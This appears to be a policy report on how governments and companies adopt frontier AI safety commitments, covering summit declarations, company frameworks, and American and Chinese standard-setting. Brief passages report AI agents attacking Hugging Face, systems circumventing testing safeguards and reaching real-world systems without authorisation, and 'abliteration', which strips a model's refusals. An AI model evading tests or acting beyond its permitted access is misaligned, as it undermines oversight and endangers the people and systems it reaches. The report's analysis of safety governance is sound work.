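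Automation could reduce the work, but it is least reliable in the languages where help is most needed. In the agent test, the AI judges disagreed with humans most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. One of the models also replied in Telugu to only about half of its Telugu tasks. The network tested two of India's languages, though India isn't a member.

Computing power is another constraint, because a thorough test may run the same model through thousands of attempts. France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to begin with light tests and look more closely only where these find something. The network has not settled whether lighter versions of a test count as good practice. If it decides they don't, fewer countries will be able to follow its methods.

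A country without a frontier developer has limited access to unreleased models, but it can still influence how others test. Singapore has no frontier developer, yet its institute led the chatbot test and half of the agent test. The institute had built its own software and had the staff to prepare a common test for eight other members.

The network could admit more countries, but CSIS recommended that newcomers first show they had enough expertise to contribute. Those that couldn't would work with the network through bodies such as the OECD or the G20. CSIS also wanted members that contributed more to have more say. These rules would help a small technical group work quickly, but would keep out many of the countries least able to test models themselves. Sierra Leone, for example, signed the Paris Declaration, which mentions the network, but is not a member. It can download the network's guidance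 and test questions for free, but has no vote on which languages the institutes test next.

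## From Seoul to Paris: who signs frontier AI safety commitments

Sierra Leone did not need an AI institute, testers or access to unreleased models to sign the Paris Declaration. Endorsement requires the least of the four levels of adoption, so almost any government can do it, and dozens have endorsed at least one text on AI since 2023. Researchers therefore have more signatures to study than laws or test results. But the totals are hard to compare because each text had its own subject and invitees.

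### Nine texts in three years

Governments signed most of these texts at AI summits in Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The Hiroshima Process started separately in 2023, when the G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since 2025 the OECD has run a reporting framework in which developers describe how they follow the code.

| Text | Governments | Companies | Notable absentees | Most demanding promise |
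|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code of conduct, October 2023 | G7 and the EU | 20 in the first round of reports, in 2025 | China | Developers manage risks throughout a model's life |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None | No leading AI power | Understand and manage the risks together |
| Seoul Declaration, 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | None | China | Closer cooperation on safety research |
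| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | None | 16 at first, later 20 | DeepSeek, Alibaba | Do not build or release a model whose risks exceed the company's own limits |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | None | China | Work on thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | 61 countries | None | United States, Britain | Broad aims only |
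| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 86 countries, later 89 | Separate voluntary pledges | No leading AI power | No concrete commitments |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | At most 21 countries, and the President of the European Commission | None | United States, China, Britain, France | Calls on developers to accept mandatory testing before release |
| Paris Declaration, 9 November 2026 | 9 countries | 9 | United States, China, Google, Meta | Comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise |

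### Why the totals are not one series

Twenty-eight countries backed the broadest government text at Bletchley, 27 in Seoul, 61 in Paris and 86 in New Delhi. On a graph, these counts would look like a standard spreading quickly. Adding the two texts from autumn 2026, backed by about 21 countries and then nine, would make it look as if governments were abandoning the standard.

The texts are about different things, so neither reading is right. According to the UK government, the Bletchley signatories agreed on an urgent need to understand AI's risks and manage them together. The 2025 Paris statement covered much more. TechCentral.ie's *More than 60 countries sign AI declaration at Paris summit* (2025) lists the digital divide, market monopolies and jobs among the statement's themes, and Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) adds environmental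 sustainability. In *AI Impact Summit 2026*, Bhavsar (2026) describes the New Delhi Declaration's seven pillars, which include economic growth, science and social empowerment. A government with no interest in dangerous capabilities could find something to like in either the Paris or the New Delhi text.

The Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement make a fairer comparison, since both dealt with risk and came only six months apart. Computer Weekly printed the Bletchley list, and the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives the Seoul list. Twenty-five countries appear on both. Brazil, China and Ireland are missing from the later list, while Mexico and New Zealand are new. China's absence mattered far more than the net loss of one country suggests.

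The largest countries have not reliably signed one text after signing another. The United States signed at Bletchley and in Seoul, refused in Paris in 2025, signed in New Delhi and signed neither of the autumn 2026 texts. Britain did the same until November, when it signed the Paris Declaration. China signed at Bletchley, in Paris in 2025 and in New Delhi, but did not sign the Seoul texts or either of the autumn 2026 texts.

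The United States refused to sign in Paris, perhaps because of a change of president, but the same administration signed in New Delhi a year later. The Indian text was less demanding. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found only voluntary initiatives in it. The United States may also have wanted to please its host for diplomatic reasons. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains, on the sidelines of the summit.

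The number of signatories also depends on who is invited. Leaders of eight countries joined President Macron's video meeting on 9 November, according to a list from the French presidency in Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper. Those eight countries and France are the nine that signed. The American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, also took part, but the United States did not sign, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The total may therefore reflect who was in the meeting more than how many governments would have accepted the text.

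The count of signatories changed even after the meeting. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, and early press reports used those figures. The list that Government.nl published on 10 November adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits Sakana AI, a Japanese company. Neither government explains the omission.

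The first six signatories may have persuaded Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone to sign, or those three governments may have needed a few more hours to clear the text. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala are slightly more likely examples of a network effect, because they joined the New Delhi Declaration after the summit, when they could see who had signed. But the declaration contains no concrete commitments, so signatories have little reason to care who else has signed.

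### Do more signatures mean weaker promises?

The New Delhi text has the most signatories and no concrete commitments, which fits Barrett's point that a treaty everyone joins may require too little. The two texts from autumn 2026 have fewer signatories but are more specific.

The Seoul summit was an exception in that more countries signed the text with stronger language. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024), signed by leaders of ten countries and the EU, called for more cooperation on "safety, innovation and inclusivity". The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a statement that was more specific about severe risks.

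Vague wording can also put countries off signing. Britain refused to sign in Paris in 2025 partly because the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance, according to a government minister's letter to the House of Lords (Twycross, 2025). The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported that the government had also mentioned national security. JD Vance, the American vice-president, worried instead that too much regulation could kill the industry. A stronger text might have persuaded Britain to sign, but probably not the United States.

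At the Paris Peace Forum in November 2026, dozens of countries signed a separate declaration on children. Macron said they had agreed that no AI system should reach children without prior testing, assessment and authorisation, according to UA.News' *UAE and dozens of countries sign AI safety declaration for children*. As he described it, the rule is stricter than anything in the frontier declaration. Australia, Germany, South Africa and Spain signed the children's declaration but were not on the frontier list, although their leaders had signed the September call. These four countries were clearly willing to sign texts on AI testing.

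The wording on children may have been easier to accept because the signatories aim for concrete results only by 2045. A promise can also sound strict but require little of the government that signs it. In the September call, governments urged companies to accept mandatory testing but did not promise to pass laws requiring it. Their own proposed steps were common standards, shared incident reports and talks about a new institution.

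Larger groups don't always produce weaker texts. The subject and the host could easily matter more than the number of signatories, and there are too few texts to tell.

### What companies did after Seoul

In 2024 companies promised more than governments did. Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each company agreed to assess its models for severe risks, decide what level of risk would be intolerable, and publish a framework explaining its approach before the Paris summit of February 2025. If it could not keep a model's risks below its limits, it would not develop or deploy the model. Sixteen companies signed at first, and four more followed. The signatories included Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, although the Chinese government had signed neither of the texts that governments agreed to in Seoul.

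Each company chose its own limits, so it could keep its promise by setting one that its models were unlikely to reach.

By late 2025 a dozen companies had published frameworks, but six signatories still had not. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded the published ones against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The companies generally did not say which capabilities would make them pause development.

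These scores rate written policies and don't measure how carefully a company tests its models or whether it follows its own policy. They show how much an outsider could hold a company to, which a foreign government needs to know before relying on the company's promise.

The Hiroshima reporting framework gives outsiders another way to compare developers, because participants all answer the same questions about how they identify, test and reduce risks. The OECD's first analysis, in 2025, covered 20 organisations, some of which did not train frontier models. Companies write their own answers and nobody audits them, so a report can show that a company has no incident procedure, for example, but not whether an existing procedure works.

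In New Delhi, Indian and foreign companies signed two more voluntary commitments. Companies have had many pledges to sign, so another signature means little unless someone checks whether they kept the previous one. Mistral AI, one of the six companies without a framework in 2025, signed the Paris Declaration a year later.

### The Paris Declaration in detail

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) begins by proposing a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework would cover misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control over a model. If the signatories write it, it could become the shared specification that company frameworks lack. They have not said who will draft it or by when. The signatories see a role for the International Network, of which Canada, France, Japan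 and Britain are individual members.

Even under a common framework, countries might have very different rules. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test methods, risk assessments and results. A regulator in Kenya could then compare two models without running either. But Kenya could read the repository without signing, so the repository, like Britain's free testing software, adds almost nothing to *b*. The most important findings, such as how close a model comes to helping someone build a weapon, are also the most likely to count as sensitive.

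One of the two forms of the promise on independent evaluation commits signatories to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, with those authorities' oversight and independent evaluation. This is demanding in France, where the EU AI Act applies, but requires little of developers in countries without such standards.

The other form applies to frontier developers in particular, who will support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already gives a few chosen testers limited access could argue that it doesn't need to change anything.

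Independent checks are rare even in published safety research. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) looked at ten papers for evidence that someone else had repeated or audited the main result, and found none. The sample was very small and coded by one person, so the true share could be as high as about 28%, but most claims would still be unchecked.

Developers made a firmer promise to build ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. This covers the stage at which the Hugging Face attack happened, since the model involved was unreleased. It can't cover copies of published weights on other people's computers. For these copies, the signatories only acknowledge the danger of users removing a model's safeguards, for example through "abliteration", which alters the weights so that the model stops refusing requests.

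The language on incidents is more cautious. Signatories recognise the value of agreeing how to classify incidents, sharing information about serious ones quickly, and "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They have not yet created an alert system, but one open only to members could give other countries a good reason to join. If an AI agent attacked a bank in Norway, a member such as Canada might receive the technical details within an hour, while a non-member might read about the attack a week later. Each new member would also make the warnings more complete.

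Governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, including employees of AI companies. Unlike a common test, a country can set these up alone.

CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power, and Stanciuc pointed out that it set no shared risk limits. Ministers in Seoul had agreed two and a half years earlier to work on thresholds for severe risks. BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments, and Libnanews found no timetable or penalties in the French announcement. So far the nine governments have endorsed only a plan to write a standard.

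Of the nine companies that signed in Paris, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had also signed the Seoul commitments. Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Hugging Face and Synthesia had not, though Hugging Face mainly hosts other people's models and Synthesia makes video tools. Google and Meta signed in Seoul but not in Paris, so fewer of the largest developers back the Paris declaration than backed the Seoul commitments.

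### Whether a careful developer loses ground

A developer that delays a model for outside tests pays the testers and loses weeks of sales. If its rivals don't wait, it may also lose some customers for good. Navaie treats the adoption of a strict code for safety research as a similar coordination problem, in which whoever goes first is at a disadvantage. The code is meant for journals, funders and laboratories. A funder that required every applicant to follow it would remove much of that disadvantage, because no researcher would bear the extra work alone.

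In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, which would require companies to coordinate, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Their statements show that they think acting alone would hurt their companies, but not how much it would. Both men also have an interest in rules that bind their competitors.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, made that objection directly. CityNews' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026) reports that he called Amodei's request for looser American antitrust rules a red flag, and said a few Silicon Valley companies should not set the bar and "pull up the ladder behind them". Common rules burden small companies more, so a large developer can gain by accepting them early. Cohere signed the Paris Declaration two months later, so Gomez evidently did not oppose every common commitment.

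A careful developer could also recover what it spends on safety if governments bought only from developers that pass independent tests, insurers charged those developers less, or customers preferred them. The effect of insurance depends heavily on how much of the damage from an accident the law makes developers pay for. Suppose independent testing costs a developer $20 million and cuts the chance of an accident causing $2 billion in damage from 2% to 0.5%. If the developer is liable for all the damage, testing saves it $30 million on average and is worthwhile even if no rival tests. If the courts would make it pay only half, testing saves it $15 million on average, which is less than the testing costs.

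The Paris signatories recognise that legal frameworks should settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. Stronger liability could therefore help early adopters more than another pledge would, though each country would have to write it into law. The declaration also mentions "clear incentives" for safety but does not promise any purchases or discounts.

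There is little public evidence on gains and losses. The small export gains from ISO 9000 are a weak guide, because AI buyers have less reason to reward safety that protects people other than themselves. OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra for safety reasons, but nobody outside the company can say how many customers it lost as a result.

The Paris signatures don't settle the question, because a company that promises to follow existing practices takes on little extra burden and has little claim to a reward. A better test would track developers' contracts, insurance premiums and release dates before and after they accepted a burdensome independent check, and compare them with those of rivals that had not accepted one. There are so few frontier developers, though, that a single large contract could distort the result.

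### Incidents as a common shock

The clearest explanation for the new texts in autumn 2026 is that AI systems had begun to cause alarming incidents. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) refers near its start to systems "circumventing testing safeguards". *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that the full statement also mentions unauthorised access to real-world systems. The attack on Hugging Face happened in July, and governments learned of further incidents over the summer.

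Warnings from inside the industry came at almost the same time. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, who launched the call with Finland's president, said the call was a response to concerns from AI companies' representatives. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* instead attributes the call to reports of worrying AI capabilities. The incidents and the warnings reached every government within weeks of each other, so their effects are hard to separate.

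In the threshold model, both raise *a*, the stand-alone benefit, in many countries at once. Both also fit the timing and content of the texts. In February the New Delhi signatories made no concrete commitments. By September about twenty leaders wanted mandatory testing and shared incident reports, and in November developers promised that they would be able to shut down models during training.

But the shock can't explain which countries signed. Every government heard the same news, yet Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. The American government had more direct access than most to the companies involved. It must have judged the drawbacks, or the politics, differently from Finland.

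The incidents also don't explain why France and Britain waited until November. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted France's absence in September, although France later hosted the Paris meeting. Perhaps Macron preferred a text that he could lead and that companies would sign. The Paris signatories cite the September call as groundwork, so it influenced the Paris text. That influence doesn't show that France gained more from signing because Finland and Norway had signed.

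Later events may help distinguish between the explanations. If incidents drove the signatures, fewer countries should sign in a quiet year and more should sign after the next attack, whatever their partners have done. If members begin to share warnings or accept each other's tests, a network effect could keep the number of signatures growing even without new incidents. An attack that affects one country far more than others would be especially informative.

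Canada may be such a case. In late November 2026 an apparent attack on its federal systems affected at least 4,600 people and organisations and some 125,000 documents in an export control system. The government described the attack as AI-enabled. Canada had already signed both autumn texts, so the attack can't have led it to sign, but it could affect how far Canada uses or requires a standard.

### Canada's proposed Technology Stability Board

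Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney proposed an international "technology stability board" in September, based on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations to governments. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed the idea with his G7 counterparts and said the board would evaluate AI models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*.

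Testing AI models would take the board well beyond the role of the financial body it is based on. A body that only recommends policies needs a small staff and its members' cooperation. One that tests unreleased models needs specialists, computing power and access to the models, and Britain's dispute with Washington showed that the American government can interfere with access. Støre drew a comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which needs far more authority because it sends inspectors to nuclear sites. The two proposals could still be combined if a board began with common reporting and later gained the power to test models.

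The board has some support in Europe. Uuk reports that the organisations that want full enforcement of the AI Act have asked EU leaders to back the board. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has offered to work with Canada and others on model evaluation and early warnings. Britain also intends to put AI near the top of the agenda when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

Matthias Spielkamp, head of the German civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, objected to the September call on grounds that also apply to a new board. He argued that negotiating a worldwide agreement would take years while companies carried on, and that the EU and the United States could already act by enforcing existing laws, including those against computer attacks. Enforcement would be quicker where those laws apply. But most of the Paris signatories have no frontier developer to prosecute, so they would gain more from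 a body that would share its findings with them.

On 3 December Solomon called the board "more urgent" and announced $2 million for cybersecurity research at Canada's AI institute. When asked whether governments had agreed to create the board, he said only that Canada was working with its allies, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

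## American and Chinese standards: adoption in competing groups

The United States and China lead frontier AI, and neither signed the September call or the Paris Declaration. Each has instead begun to gather its own group of partners.

A large exporter gains less than a small one from joining a common standard. A developer in a small country may need foreign regulators to accept its tests before it can sell much. American developers already sell almost everywhere, because few governments require tests and few buyers have an equally good alternative. The United States will therefore have a low *b*, the value of matching partners, until the countries that buy its models require tests. In the accounting study, too, the largest economies responded least to their partners' decisions.

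An exporter may also prefer no common standard to one that a rival wrote. Suppose a common standard is worth 4 to the country whose test it uses and 2 to the other country. If keeping separate standards is worth 1 to each, both will hold out for their own test but would accept the other's as a last resort. If it is worth 3, neither will accept the other's test. A big home market or a loyal group of partners makes separate standards more attractive, so each country that joins one of the groups may make a worldwide standard slightly less likely.

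In remarks reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, President Trump gave a blunter reason for the two countries to keep apart: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He said the United States was one to two years ahead.

Other countries may be able to adopt both standards. If matching all its partners is worth 10 to a user state, and 60% of them are in the American group and 30% in the Chinese one, the American standard brings it 6 and the Chinese standard 3. If the burden of adopting each standard is 2, the country does best by adopting both. If the burden is 5, it adopts only the American one. Groups with light requirements should therefore share many members, unless one group forbids its members to join the other, while demanding standards should split countries into camps.

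### American partnerships and American safety rules

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does most of the American government's work on testing frontier models. Its parent agency, NIST, relaunched a consortium of companies and universities in 2026. FedScoop reports that the consortium has six task groups, including ones on testing, the science of evaluation, and chemical and biological security. It had grown from about 200 members to about 280 before the relaunch, but NIST had not published records of its meetings or results. Any standards it writes will be voluntary.

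A July 2025 executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, directed the Commerce Department to support the export of complete AI packages: chips and data centres, data systems, models, security measures, and applications for fields such as health care or farming. Companies that propose a package must explain how they will keep its models secure and must obey export controls, but the order does not require them to test the models for dangerous capabilities. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of economic affairs, described the commercial aim as making American-led systems "the global default".

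Helberg also runs Pax Silica, the American-led alliance on AI supply chains, which began in December 2025 with the United States and five partners. By the following summer it had 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Bean notes criticism that the group is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. In June 2026, 35 countries signed its declaration on AI opportunity. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) quotes Helberg saying governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".

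That same month the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the department had cited a risk that the models could be compromised and fall into the wrong hands. The order was binding and based on danger, but it applied to only one company. Another government could not have adopted it, because it did not specify a test that a model could pass.

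The White House accord of 29 September is closer to a safety standard. The Associated Press reported, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. Google and Meta, both large developers, did not take part in the Paris Declaration six weeks later. But the accord is voluntary, and unless the companies agree on tests and thresholds, each auditor will check a company against that company's own policy.

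On 15 November the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology and to protect the ports, power supplies and networks that AI depends on. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) adds that the signatories will set up working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains and security.

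| American measure | Main subject | Safety standard? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI and the NIST consortium | Test methods | Yes, in preparation | No |
| Export packages | Sales, with security measures | No | Only on companies that take part |
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Foreign access | No, a decision about two models | Yes |
| White House accord | Company controls and audits | Partly, without common tests | No |
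| San Francisco Declaration | Supply chains and infrastructure | No | No |

Counts of adoption can easily include commitments that don't require model testing. An editorial in The National, an Emirati newspaper, presented the San Francisco Declaration and the children's declaration from Paris as examples of the UAE's approach to regulating AI. Both are real commitments, but a country could fulfill the San Francisco Declaration without anyone testing a model. Protecting a model's weights from theft does help safety, but it doesn't show the government what authorized users could do with the model.

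### China's standards and its new organisation

One of the technical documents behind China's binding AI rules is more specific than anything the American government requires. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, requires a company to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. Testers draw at least 1,000 at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of the questions it should answer.

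This is a proper evaluation standard, with a sample size and a pass mark. But most of the 31 risks concern what a model tells the public, such as political content the state forbids, discrimination or private information. A model that can find new security flaws in a browser could still pass.

Other Chinese documents address dangerous capabilities, but they are voluntary. The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI, covers cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for risks that no developer should accept. This structure is similar to OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds, and in both frameworks the developer judges whether a model has crossed a line.

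China's main diplomatic effort is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (China Economic Review, 2026) names Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon among them. The Arabic news site Arab48 counts ten African and twelve Asian founders. No major Western democracy joined (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

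The agreement commits WAICO to making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). This is a principle rather than a standard. WAICO's founders have endorsed an organisation that might later write or recommend standards.

In the meantime, China offers them access and training. President Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, and cooperation with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the Arab League and the African Union, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). If the places went only to WAICO's other 28 founders in equal shares, each would get about 36 a year. Most of the government AI institutes had no more than 30 staff in 2024, so even a few dozen well-trained people would matter in a country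 that has no institute. Their effect would depend on what they learn. A course on using AI in farming would not help with model testing, but a course built around Chinese test methods could lead a new regulator to adopt them.

WAICO's members also complain about safety rules themselves. Pakistan, one of the founders, told the UN Security Council in September that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this partly as a criticism of American controls on chip exports. A country that shares Pakistan's view may reject a testing requirement even if the test is good, because it suspects that rich countries will use the results to deny it technology.

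China also works through older international bodies, including the AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC. It has been especially active in the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology. *Chinese tech groups shaping UN facial recognition standards* (Financial Times, 2019) reported that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Developing countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt ITU standards as policy, and China had agreed to supply some of them with the equipment.

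### What travels with a sale

The facial recognition case is the best-known example of a standard following an export, but it doesn't show that the sale caused the adoption. A government without the staff to write its own technical rules may adopt ITU standards regardless of who sells it the cameras. To separate these two explanations, a researcher would need to find a country that changed its rules after buying from China and a similar country that bought elsewhere and kept its rules unchanged.

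Some frontier AI safeguards reach other countries as part of the product. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face's staff tried to use closed American models for defense, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the Security Council that his team used an open Chinese model instead. His company hosts open models, so he has an interest in the story. Still, it shows how an American developer's rule about cyber assistance can bind a customer abroad without any government adopting it. Safeguards spread much less through models with published weights, since users can remove them.

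Contracts are more promising evidence. The UAE has signed several with American suppliers, and two of the agreements come with conditions.

- In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Microsoft's announcement describes a binding agreement, with assurances to both governments, on the secure and responsible development of AI. Part of that could amount to a safety standard, but the public description doesn't name a test.
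- In May 2025 the UAE reached an AI agreement with the United States. According to a White House fact sheet, it promised to bring its national security regulations closer to America's, including protections to stop others from getting hold of American technology.

The second agreement comes closest to showing a purchase changing a national rule, but that rule covers who may have the chips, not how models should be tested. American controls reach other countries in much the same way. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A data centre owner in Malaysia who wants American chips therefore has a strong reason to check who is renting them.

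There is no documented case of a government buying American or Chinese AI and then making the seller's safety test a legal requirement, but the public record is thin because governments rarely publish such contracts. On the evidence so far, AI exports have spread security rules much more reliably than safety standards, probably because the American government requires security rules, but not safety tests, as a condition of sale.

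If every American AI export package had to include CAISI's test results in a standard format, buyers in countries such as Kenya and Kazakhstan would receive comparable reports without asking. A ministry that learned to read these reports would have some reason to request them from other suppliers, and the test would gain value with each new buyer through a network effect. China could also attach its own tests to the systems it sells, which might produce two incompatible sets of reports.

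### Countries in both groups

Kazakhstan is the clearest example of a country in both camps. It belongs to Pax Silica and was a founding member of WAICO. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, attended the opening in Shanghai and praised China's leadership. Neither membership requires Kazakhstan to change how anyone develops or tests a model, so it can easily keep both, as we would expect from the example of the user state.

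The UAE's agreements align it more closely with the United States than with China, but it uses technology from both countries. It belongs to Pax Silica, which was signed in San Francisco, and has recent agreements with OpenAI. *K2-Think* (2025) describes one of the UAE's best-known models, a reasoning model that a university in Abu Dhabi built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and ran on chips from the American company Cerebras. Alibaba had released that version of Qwen under a licence with no safety conditions, so the university did not have to adopt a Chinese standard to use it.

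Brazil followed the EU in drafting its AI law but joined China to get a say in a new organisation. Britain and Japan signed the Paris Declaration without the United States on 9 November, then joined the United States in signing the San Francisco Declaration six days later. These countries treat safety texts, supply agreements and development aid as separate questions, and so far nobody has forced them to combine them.

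Countries may not always be able to avoid choosing between the American and Chinese groups. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning, asked about the San Francisco Declaration, said China opposed "closed, exclusive groupings" in AI. The United States says Pax Silica isn't meant to isolate anyone, but its members have promised to work together against smuggling and economic coercion, and Washington could decide that a partner with close Chinese ties is a security risk. That country would then have to choose a group based on chips and models, and its safety standard would follow from that choice. Once its inspectors had learned one system, lock-in would make switching hard.

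Six of the ten San Francisco signatories are also in the International Network: the United States, Australia, Britain, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. They could bring the network's test methods to the other four signatories, India, Israel, Qatar and the UAE. The declaration's working groups would be one place to do this, though none is specifically about testing.

### How exporters gain and lose

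The country that sells a frontier model decides who sees it first, an advantage that other countries can't get by adopting a standard early. The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and Britain's dispute over testing access showed that the American government can withhold a model even from close allies.

Each time Washington cuts off access to American models, it gives buyers a reason to look for other suppliers. A hospital that builds its records system on an American model has to consider what happens if it loses access. If the hospital has already downloaded the weights of a Chinese model, that model will keep working whatever either government decides. The hospital may therefore prefer the Chinese model even if it is weaker or less secure.

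Something similar seems to have happened with chips. According to InfoCom, Nvidia said in its annual report that it had effectively been shut out of China's market for data-centre computing by the end of its 2026 financial year, and that its absence had helped competitors build larger communities of customers and developers. Nvidia wants to sell chips in China, so it has every reason to stress this harm. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who supports tight limits, also said that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, which they could buy with a licence, as they tried to build their own. He thought these companies were probably many years behind.

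If both are right, the restrictions have preserved an American lead while shrinking the network of users of American hardware. The balance between these two effects is hard to judge, and it matters for safety as well as trade, because a developer that uses only Chinese chips and software does not need American approval.

China's position is almost the reverse of America's. By publishing model weights, it gains users very quickly but gives up most of its control over those users. A company in Brazil that runs Qwen on its own computers can ignore any Chinese safety standard, and so can the attackers who, Bessent claims, use Chinese models. China may gain goodwill, and supporters in bodies such as the ITU, but researchers have not measured either gain. They also have not measured how many countries have followed the standards of the country that supplies their AI.

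### What Washington and Beijing could share

Von Ingersleben-Seip (2023), in *Competition and Cooperation in Artificial Intelligence Standard Setting*, found that American and Chinese experts readily worked together on technical AI standards, while governments were much less willing to agree on ethical ones. She explains the difference by who takes part, what they discuss and the strategic situation they face. Engineers in technical bodies mostly want products to work together, while diplomats in international organisations argue about values and often about power. She describes the analysis as preliminary, but it fits the AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC well, since the American standards institute runs the secretariat and the first meeting, in 2018, took place in Beijing.

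Frontier safety tests fall between her two categories. How many times to repeat a test is a technical question, but how much risk of a biological attack a government should accept is an ethical question that also affects national security. Her finding suggests that the two countries might agree on a method of measurement while each sets its own limit.

They could also keep their own standards and publish a crosswalk, a table that matches each requirement in one document to its nearest equivalent in the other. NIST and Singapore did this in 2023 for the American AI Risk Management Framework and Singapore's testing framework, AI Verify. A company that has met a requirement in one framework can reuse much of the paperwork for the other.

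A crosswalk matches topics more easily than results. China's basic security requirements and OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra both include a refusal rate. Astra's was 91.5%, below the Chinese pass mark of 95%, but Astra wouldn't necessarily fail in China, because OpenAI's test covered only forbidden cyber assistance, while the Chinese standard uses a general list of questions that a model shouldn't answer. A table that put the two numbers in the same row could mislead readers. To learn how the scores relate, the two sides would have to run both tests on the same model. A model with published weights would be suitable, since neither country would have to reveal a secret.

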